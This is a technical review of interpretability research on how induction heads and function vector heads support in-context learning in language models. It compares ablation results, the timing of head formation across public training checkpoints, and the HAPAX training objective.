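The results of removing heads are harder to interpret in small models with feed-forward layers. If a feed-forward layer uses two heads but works fairly well with either, removing them one at a time might make both look unimportant. Removing a head that has no real role might also disrupt a feed-forward layer by shifting its inputs, which would make the head look important. The rescaling before the output can also hide the importance of heads that do similar things.

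The paper lists two results as unexplained. One induction head in the six-layer model with feed-forward parts had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from the other induction heads. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it changed the model's predictions much as undoing the phase change would.

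Olsson and colleagues ran no such ablations on the full-scale models because they would have taken too much compute. Where they did run ablations, they tested each head on 10,000 texts at each checkpoint. Their largest model has 1,000 times as many parameters as their smallest full-scale one and 50 times as many heads (1,600 against 32), so removing each head in turn would take roughly 50,000 times as much compute per checkpoint. Testing a handful of heads at the final checkpoint would have taken far less, and later researchers did roughly this.

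### Induction heads that translate and match patterns

For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues gave examples instead. They described three heads in their 40-layer model, all of which attend in the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. One of them mostly copies repeated text.

Another is the translation head mentioned earlier, which has a low copying score. Given the same sentence in three languages, it attends from each word to the place in an earlier version that corresponds to the word that should come next. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order, with jumps where the word order differs.

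The third head handled a made-up classification task. Each line of the prompt had two words and a number: a month and an animal were labelled 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. At the colon before each number, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on the corresponding position in earlier lines of the same category. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with it. (The paper's table puts this head in layer 8 and its text in layer 26.)

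These examples make the fuzzy form of induction plausible. If earlier layers represent "April" and "January" similarly, a head that matches its query to similar keys will treat them alike without any extra mechanism. But the researchers picked these heads because they were striking, and did not test whether the model could still translate or classify with them removed. A head can attend to the right tokens even if other parts of the model produce the translation or classification.

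*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) adds the missing removal experiments, and its results only partly fit the 2022 picture. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text verbatim, from concept induction heads, which copy meanings. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect verbatim copying. Removing the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still do the other tasks. With 32 token heads removed, it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear. So large models do seem to have something like fuzzy induction, and it seems to rely largely on different heads from literal induction. A test on repeated random tokens would tend to find the token heads.

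### How the 2022 paper graded its evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence separately for small and large models, and for two claims: that induction heads contribute some of the in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. These are their grades for the second claim.

| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward parts | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
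| Changes coincide in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing heads | Strong | Medium | None |
| Examples of abstract heads | None | None | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the weights | Weak | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy |

They rated the ablations as strong evidence for the weaker claim in both kinds of small model. They rated the overall evidence in large models as medium for both claims.

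"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". That seems generous, because the rating rests on changes that coincide in training runs with few checkpoints. Still, the paper clearly marks where its case is weak, and later work disagreed with it on those points.

### Function vector heads

In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues reported a different mechanism for few-shot tasks. When a prompt shows examples of a task, such as "give the opposite", certain heads, called function vector heads, output a vector that represents the task. If researchers add this function vector to the model's internal state while it reads a prompt without useful examples, the model often still carries out the task.

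Yin and Steinhardt find them with a score from Todd and colleagues. For one head and one task, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly, and average the head's output. Call this average *ā*.
2. Take prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot: cold, tall: short" might become "hot: short, tall: cold".
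3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by *ā*. The score is how much the replacement raises the model's output for the correct answer.

function vector score = *f*(shuffled prompt, head set to *ā*)[*y*] − *f*(shuffled prompt)[*y*]

Here *f*( )[*y*] is the model's output for the correct answer *y*. A high score means the head's average output restores some of the task information that shuffling destroyed. Because *ā* is an average over many prompts, it can't contain the answer to a particular query. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over many tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

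They applied the function vector score and the prefix-matching score to 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. The top 2 percent of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads rank similarly high on the function vector score.

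### Removal with exclusion

This correlation makes ablations hard to interpret, because if some heads do both jobs, removing the top induction heads also removes function vector heads, and either could explain a drop in accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without correcting for this overlap. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task data, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads reduced it most.

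They then repeated the experiment with a method they call exclusion. They removed the *n* highest-scoring induction heads that were not among the top 2 percent of function vector heads. When removing function vector heads, they likewise spared the top 2 percent of induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

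In models with more than 345 million parameters, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected it no more than removing random heads.

That last result is surprising, because the 2022 ablations were most decisive in small models. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the decisive 2022 results came from removing single heads, with attention held fixed, in models without feed-forward layers. The percentages are also coarse in small models. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads, so its top 2 percent is a single head. Even so, the finding that induction heads account for nearly all of the token-loss difference may not carry over from attention-only models to ordinary ones of similar size.

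Exclusion is also limited because it spares only the top 2 percent of induction heads, and the typical function vector head ranks just below that. Many of the function vector heads removed in the second experiment must therefore have had prefix-matching scores well above their model's average, though these scores may still have been low in absolute terms, because most heads hardly match prefixes at all. The experiment shows fairly firmly that large models can lose their more specialised induction heads and keep most of their few-shot accuracy. It is weaker evidence that induction plays no part in the heads that remain.

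### The case that induction heads are essential

A year earlier, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two models, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

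Some of their tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have memorised. In one, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it labelled pairs of words by category, with "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) as Foo and "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession) as Bar. They chose the examples so that a head could not solve the word task by matching the query's words exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten examples; guessing would give 50%.

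| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed | 3% induction removed | 3% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing induction heads reduced Llama-3-8B almost to guessing on the letter task. InternLM2-20B lost much less accuracy, and still labelled 89 percent of the word pairs correctly with 69 induction heads removed. The word "essential" therefore describes the role of induction heads in Llama-3-8B better than in InternLM2-20B.

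On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1 percent of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On sentiment analysis, removing induction heads left the model slightly less accurate with examples than without. But on hate speech detection, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

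Their most specific test left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it did more damage than removal. When applied to 3 percent of heads, it lowered accuracy on the letters to 61.2 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for removal. Perhaps a head forced to attend to the wrong places adds misleading information, whereas the average output that replaces a removed head is fairly harmless.

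This is good evidence that the heads work by looking back at what followed similar tokens, but it does not distinguish induction heads from function vector heads. In these prompts the token after each colon is a label, so the block stops the final colon from attending to any example label. A function vector head might well need those labels too. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that in three Pythia models the task-sensitive heads that support the correct answer put 34 to 52 percent of their attention on example labels.

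The measurements in the two studies conflict less than their conclusions. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt also found a substantial effect before they excluded heads that act as both induction and function vector heads. They suspect that the earlier study attributed the effect of these overlapping heads to induction. This is plausible, but experiments on Llama 2 and Pythia cannot confirm it for Llama-3-8B. The tasks also differ. A Foo-or-Bar prompt always contains the correct label, so the model can copy it, unlike the answer in a task such as giving antonyms. Induction heads could therefore matter much more for Crosbie and Shutova's tasks.

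Some newer results fit this reading. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences whose structure they had to infer from the context. Removing the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

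### Where the two kinds of head meet

Sorting heads into induction heads and function vector heads may be too crude. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum, so that after "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5" it answers "3 + 3 =" with 7. Removing six heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time. The paper argues that these heads are arranged much like an induction circuit but carry forward an operation, "+1", instead of a token. They also resemble function vector heads, because each contributes part of a vector that represents the operation. If this is right, some function vector heads may be doing a kind of induction that the test on random tokens cannot detect.

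How much a model relies on each kind of head may also depend on how it was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to their input. One was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. Another started shallow and grew during training by having its middle layers duplicated. The third passed its input through the same block of layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Removing the heads that ranked highest for induction reduced few-shot performance and raised loss late in the context more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function vector heads remained important in all three models. Yin and Steinhardt's finding for large models may therefore hold mainly for models with the standard design and training.

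Wang raises a more general problem with removing heads in groups, which is that their effects can cancel out. Among the task-sensitive heads in the Pythia models, one group supported the correct answer and another suppressed it. In a model with 410 million parameters, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed it by almost nothing. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two tasks and three models. The tasks were hard for these models (one scored 54.6 percent where guessing gives 50), so the balance might differ in a model that does them well.

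The same arithmetic could apply to induction heads. If some of them help with a few-shot task and others promote a wrong answer copied from the examples, removing all of them could leave accuracy unchanged. If removing them hurts accuracy no more than removing random heads does, the group's net effect is small, but individual heads could still matter.

### What removal from a finished model leaves open

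All of these removals come after the model has learned with its heads in place, so they show which heads it relies on now but not which ones it needed in order to learn.

Removing a large model's induction heads at the end of training might not lower its few-shot accuracy, even if its function vector heads could never have formed without them. Yin and Steinhardt take this possibility seriously, because many function vector heads have high prefix-matching scores earlier in training. They leave testing this, by removing induction heads during training, to future work. Removing a head after training can also make it seem more necessary than it is. The model may fail without the head only because it has come to depend on that head, when the same model trained without it might have found another solution.

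Olsson and colleagues repeated their 2022 ablations at every checkpoint, so the results also show when small models began to depend on induction heads. But the models were always trained with every head intact. The smeared-key experiment did change training, but only by making induction easier. To learn whether later abilities need induction heads to form first, researchers have to make induction harder or less rewarding while the model trains, for example by suppressing copying.

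## What public checkpoints show about the abilities that come later

To judge whether function vector heads could have formed without induction heads, researchers need to know, among other things, which formed first. A finished model doesn't show this, but a few developers release checkpoints from throughout training, so outside researchers can test each one for heads and abilities without paying for a training run. Most of this research uses Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, or OLMo and OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

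These public histories begin at very different points.

| Model | First checkpoint after training starts | End of training | Share of training already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | 300 billion tokens | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 3,048 billion tokens | 0.07% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 5,117 billion tokens | 0.4% |

In Pythia, the phase change comes at about 2 billion tokens. If OLMo and OLMoE changed at a similar point, OLMo's first public checkpoint falls in the middle of the change and OLMoE's falls long after it. Aoyama and Wilcox concluded in 2025 that Pythia was the only family whose public checkpoints covered the change. They left out BLOOM, a multilingual model, because its checkpoints probably begin too late. So nearly all the public evidence about the change comes from one family. The Pythia models were trained on the same texts as one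 another, in the same order, so they are not independent trials. The same is true of Anthropic's models.

### Few-shot accuracy rises before function vector heads appear

Yin and Steinhardt measured seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. At every checkpoint they averaged the prefix-matching scores of the top 2 percent of induction heads and the function vector scores of the top 2 percent of function vector heads. They also measured few-shot accuracy.

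In all seven models, induction heads appeared before function vector heads. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), and their scores climbed gradually until training ended. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared and kept climbing long afterwards.

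Accuracy therefore started to rise about 15,000 steps before function vector heads were detectable. This is hard to reconcile with the view that function vector heads produce few-shot ability and induction heads do not. Induction heads are the obvious candidate for the early gains because some tasks reward copying. If every example in a prompt ends in "positive" or "negative", a model that copies either label will be right about half the time, while a model that has not identified which words count as answers will almost never be right. Yin and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and function vector heads to the later improvement.

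But the timing is also consistent with other causes, because models learn many other things in the same period. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested Pythia-1B on subject–verb agreement (choosing "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks"). Its accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. A model that has just learned that much about English would probably improve at few-shot tasks even without induction heads.

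Some function vector heads may begin to represent tasks well before step 16,000 but score poorly until the rest of the model can turn their output into the right answer. For example, a model that knows no French can't produce the French word, even if one of its heads already encodes "translate into French".

### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Many of the heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had high prefix-matching scores earlier in training, some comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. These scores rose at the same time as other heads' scores, then fell as the function vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change, and those that ended up as induction heads had low function vector scores throughout training.

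Much of the one-way pattern, in which induction heads became function vector heads but not the reverse, follows from the order in which the two kinds of head appeared. When induction heads formed, no head had a substantial function vector score, so none could have changed from a function vector head into an induction head. That change was possible only later in training, and its absence then is some evidence.

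Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. One is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this account, the model learns induction first, later training builds on it, and the more effective function vector mechanism then replaces it in some heads. This explains the heads that switch and the decline in their prefix-matching scores. It also fits the finding that large finished models can lose their more specialised induction heads and keep most of their few-shot accuracy. It does not explain the function vector heads whose prefix-matching scores were low throughout training. Those heads evidently never did induction, although they might have relied on induction heads elsewhere in the model as they formed.

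Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. A head with several uses would spread its attention more widely and score lower on a test for any one of them, so its prefix-matching score could fall even if it still did induction when that was useful. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of damage, which is surprising if induction is part of how these heads work. But many of the heads they removed still ranked well above average for prefix matching, which weakens the objection and leaves both explanations possible.

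Heads that copy whole words may develop in a similar way. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who distinguished token induction heads from concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for the latter using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test for a single head goes like this:

1. Give the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, and save the head's output just before the word is due to recur.
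2. Replace everything in the first half of the prompt with other tokens, so that the model has no way of knowing which word is due.
3. Insert the saved output at the same position, let the model read "w", and measure how much more likely "ax" has become.

A head that copies only the next token would help predict "w" but not "ax", so a head that makes "ax" more likely has probably carried information about the whole word.

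Feucht and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a newer OLMo model. Some of its strongest concept heads had been good at copying single tokens before they began to copy concepts. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. They suspect, based on their removal experiments, that the two kinds of copying are still partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo-2-7B. This might make any switch from one kind to the other harder to see.

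Concept heads and function vector heads overlap somewhat. In each of the two Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head ranked highest on both scores. But in translation, transferring the outputs of concept heads from one prompt to another changes which word the model gives, while transferring those of function vector heads changes the language it gives the word in.

In each of these cases, a head that copied tokens early in training later did something more abstract. Because the same head is involved, this is better evidence of a connection than the order of appearance alone, but it doesn't show that the later function depends on the earlier one. A model that could not form induction heads might have developed function vector heads directly, perhaps more slowly.

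### How early the induction circuit forms

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a preprint by Yongzhong Xu, measures when the circuit forms in three models. Each test text has 256 random tokens, in which a pair AB occurs once, and ends with another A. Xu counts a head as an induction head if, at the final A, it gives B at least 50 times the average attention it gives to other positions. In a text of that length, this threshold is about a sixth of the head's attention.

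By this test, the induction circuit had reached its final size of a few heads by 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. All three points are within about the first 2 percent of each model's training.

They are better read as upper bounds. OLMoE's date is simply its first public checkpoint, so its circuit could have formed at any time before that. For Pythia, Xu's main comparison jumps from 1.1 billion tokens to 6.3 billion. A separate check in the same preprint found a head with a score of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, so at least one induction head was in place by then. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's date. OLMo's date is uncertain for another reason: one of Xu's tables has the first of its final induction heads in place at 2 billion tokens, but the text puts the first appearance at about 10 billion. (Xu also counts 30 measurements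 in all, while the list of checkpoints has 26.)

The percentages also depend on how long each run lasted. OLMoE trained on 17 times as many tokens as Pythia, so the same number of tokens is a far smaller share of its training. The change came within the first 2 percent of training in these three runs, but that isn't a rule for predicting when another model will change.

### Attention sinks spread later

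Researchers call a head that attends mostly to the first token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to some token even when none is useful.

Xu found that the share of heads that were sinks rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped in OLMo. In Pythia, it was 11 percent at 6 billion tokens, 46 percent at 80 billion and 58 percent at the end of training. In OLMoE, it rose from 4 percent at 20 billion tokens to 42 percent at 104 billion and 76 percent at the end. In OLMo, it went from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint Xu sampled. None of the models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint.

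Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as the induction circuit. Xu counts sinks as formed when half of all heads are sinks, and a lower threshold would give a much smaller gap. In OLMoE, a tenth of heads were sinks by 41 billion tokens, about twice the token count at which Xu dates its induction circuit. Pythia reached a tenth at 6 billion tokens, the checkpoint where Xu dates its induction circuit. Sinks seem to first appear soon after induction heads, or possibly alongside them, and then take far longer to spread. If OLMoE's induction heads formed well before its first public checkpoint, its gap would be larger than Xu reports.

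Xu says that OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same text collection, DCLM, and so attributes the difference between OLMo's jump and OLMoE's gradual rise to their architectures. But Bayazit and colleagues sampled OLMo-1B's training text from Dolma. They may have used an earlier release of the model, but if Xu's OLMo also trained on Dolma, the data could explain the difference equally well.

Attention sinks show why appearing later is weak evidence of dependence. They became widespread after the induction circuit had formed, just as function vector heads appeared after induction heads in Pythia, but there is no obvious reason to think that sinks need induction heads, and they may just take longer to learn. Timing is more useful for ruling out dependence, because an ability can't depend on a part that doesn't exist yet.

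### The heads in the circuit change

The induction circuit does not keep the same members after it forms. Xu compared the heads that passed the test when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end:

overlap = number of heads in both circuits / number of heads in at least one of them

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With so few heads, models with similar overlaps can have changed in different ways. The counts imply that about five heads passed early in both Pythia and OLMoE, and that two of the five lasted in each model. In OLMo, one early head seems to have lasted and been joined by two others. Strong heads changed as well as borderline ones. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

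Xu removed heads to test whether those that had lost the induction pattern still contributed to induction. In Pythia, three early induction heads turned into sinks. Removing them when the circuit first appeared lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made almost no difference. In OLMoE, one of the heads that lost the pattern now attended to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. Removing that head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This makes sense if OLMoE uses something like the position-based circuit in GPT-2, which also starts by finding the earlier copy.

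These results are fragile because the models gave the right answer only about 4 to 5 percent of the time at the end of training, even with all their heads, so a difference of a few points depends on a small number of correct answers. Xu partly addressed this by comparing each removal with several removals of random heads from the same layers. Each model also had only one training run, and different heads might make these changes in another run.

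If the turnover is real, a later ability could depend on the model doing induction without depending on any particular induction head. Removing the induction heads present at the end of training would then be a poor test of what the ability needed while it was forming, because many of the early induction heads would no longer be among them.

Some of the heads that Xu classed as sinks may be of the kind that Yin and Steinhardt saw turning into function vector heads. Xu classified heads using random tokens, which contain no task for a function vector head to represent. Such a head might attend mostly to the first token on that input, yet represent the task when given a few-shot prompt. To check this, researchers would need to apply Xu's test and Yin and Steinhardt's test to the same heads in the same training run.

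### Internal features keep changing after accuracy levels off

Besides attention heads, researchers can follow features through training. Features are patterns in a model's internal vectors that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers can extract a list of features from each checkpoint separately, but there is then no direct way to match the lists. Bayazit and colleagues instead used a crosscoder, a small network that learns a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint has its own weights for translating between the shared features and its internal vectors.

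They then estimated how much each feature helped the model prefer the correct verb form at each of three checkpoints, and calculated the share that belonged to each:

share for checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / (sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints)

In Pythia-1B, features tied to particular tokens generally gave way to more abstract ones, such as features for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had a share of 0.53 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. At the same points, a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the internal vectors kept changing until 3 trillion.

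This matches Xu's account of induction, in which the model learns the function early and the parts that carry it out change afterwards. The evidence is indirect, though, because Bayazit and colleagues tested grammar rather than induction, looked only at the middle layer, estimated the effects from gradients, and labelled the features by hand.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that models change fastest before induction heads form. It tracked features in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The number of new features per step fell about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps, and about another 10-fold over the rest of training. Induction heads therefore appear around the end of the busiest period. Most features may still form later, because the rest of training is 142 times as long as those first 1,000 steps. Studies that sample checkpoints evenly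 would miss most of the early activity. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this by placing 20 of its 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model before step 10,000.

### Models become worse at predicting how people read

Aoyama and Wilcox studied something that gets worse around the phase change. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. If a language model's probabilities resemble people's expectations, then a word's surprisal, another name for the model's loss on that word, should help to predict how long people spend on it. Aoyama and Wilcox measured how much it helps:

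fit to reading = log-likelihood of reading times predicted with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

This fit improves early in training and then declines, even as the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler had earlier found the peak at around 2 billion tokens in Pythia models of every size, and suggested that it depended on the amount of training text. But Pythia also goes through the phase change at that point, so its checkpoints can't separate the two explanations.

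Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different amounts of text per step, which moved the phase change to very different token counts. The peak moved with it in three of four collections of reading times. The exception, MECO, has known errors in its data. This is good evidence that the peak is not tied to 2 billion tokens, though the peak and the phase change could still share a cause.

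One possible reason for the decline is that induction makes repeated words too predictable. A model may give a surname a very high probability because it occurred several pages earlier, while a human reader has no such exact memory. If so, removing induction heads should improve the fit to reading times. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with higher prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit more on one collection of reading times, with a correlation of 0.7. In the GPT-2 models, the correlation was mostly negative. Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, which is odd because a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads should easily remain significant after a correction for 200 tests. The conflicting signs are a better reason to doubt that particular heads cause the decline.

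They also intervened during training. In some two-layer models, they added a penalty for attending where an induction head would attend, calculated on repeated sequences of random tokens:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention given to tokens that followed earlier copies)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on copying, which lowered prefix-matching scores almost to zero. The models also gained less from context. In other models, Aoyama and Wilcox penalised attention along grammatical links instead. Both penalties reduced the later decline in some cases, but the grammatical one worked better. The copying penalty gave mixed results, and on MECO it made the final fit worse at both strengths they tried.

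Among their unmodified models, the model with no attention layers did not decline when the one- and two-layer models began to. The one-layer model has no induction heads, so the start of the decline seems to require attention but not induction. Induction heads may add to the decline in deeper models, but they are probably not its only cause.

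## Changing what the model is trained to predict

Aoyama and Wilcox penalised their models for attending where an induction head would attend. Kerem Şahin and colleagues tried similar penalties before settling on the method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. A penalty calculated on repeated random tokens did not stop the models from copying in ordinary text. A penalty calculated on the training text itself lowered prefix-matching scores, but the models learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. Resetting strong induction heads to random weights during training left a small model with about three times as many as it would otherwise have had.

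So the models ended up copying as long as copying lowered the loss. These failures also cast some doubt on Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty, which they calculated on random tokens, although their models did gain less from context. Şahin and colleagues then left attention unchanged and changed which predictions count in training.

### Ignoring whatever could be copied

They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads the whole text as usual, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the context:

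HAPAX loss = −(1/|*U*|) × sum of log *p*(*x_t* | earlier tokens) over the positions *t* in *U*

Here *U* is the set of positions where the pair (*x*_(*t*−1), *x_t*) has not occurred before. In "the cat sat while the cat slept", *U* excludes the second "cat", because "the cat" has already occurred. It includes the second "the", which repeats an earlier token but follows "while" for the first time, so an induction head could not have predicted it. It also includes "slept", where an induction head would wrongly predict "sat".

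The "slept" case affects how to read the results. HAPAX leaves out any pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared, so if the current token has occurred before, the right answer at a counted position is never a token that followed it earlier. HAPAX therefore both stops rewarding copying and makes it an error at every position that still counts, and a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever came next last time.

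Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's design, settings and training text to train two models with 1 billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX. Each model trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps, but the HAPAX model was not trained to predict 31.7 percent of those tokens. Many of the omitted tokens would have been easy to predict anyway, such as "the" after "of", so the model also lost some practice at common phrases.

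A model might copy badly just because it trained on fewer predictions. As a control, the researchers trained a third model that skipped the same number of predictions in each text, but at random positions. They ran it for only 5,000 steps to save compute. In their copying test, each model saw 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. At step 5,000 the normal model got this right 93.7 percent of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5 percent and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. The choice of positions clearly caused the difference.

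By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent below the normal model's. If the normal model was still at around 94 percent, the HAPAX model must have climbed back to roughly 30 percent, so some copying seems to have developed slowly without direct reward.

### What happened to the heads

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads abruptly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and its score rose over about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX heads that attended to the right token often failed to copy it. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the normal model. One would expect this if the HAPAX model had learned to avoid repetition, because it would first have to find the token to avoid.

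Some prefix matching may also need little training of its own once previous-token heads exist. These heads are useful for joining word fragments, so models probably learn them with or without induction. The researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still very low, but the three heads with the highest scores also ranked among the top five at the end of training. A few heads seem to start out with a slight bias toward the induction pattern and show it once information about the previous token is available.

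### Answering when there is nothing to copy

The main test used 34 tasks the paper calls abstractive, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore tested every task twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with examples chosen so that none contained the right answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

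| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letter rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

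With ordinary prompts, the two models have nearly the same average score. The HAPAX model does much worse than the normal model on the three classification tasks but slightly better on the other 31, at 20.4 percent against 18.8. On extractive tasks, where the answer is always in the prompt, it does far worse. When asked for the first of three listed items, the normal model was right 94.9 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1 percent.

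HAPAX's advantage in the scores with the answer kept out probably overstates its ability. In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation comes before every answer, so a model that has learned to avoid what followed that punctuation earlier will avoid all the example answers. When the right answer is never among them, avoiding them can only help. The effect can be strong in sentiment classification. The HAPAX model scored 17.4 percent with ordinary prompts, well below what guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give, and 36.8 percent when all five examples had the opposite label. A larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters went from 28.8 to 86.7 percent. A model that was just good at judging sentiment would not improve like this when every example has the opposite label.

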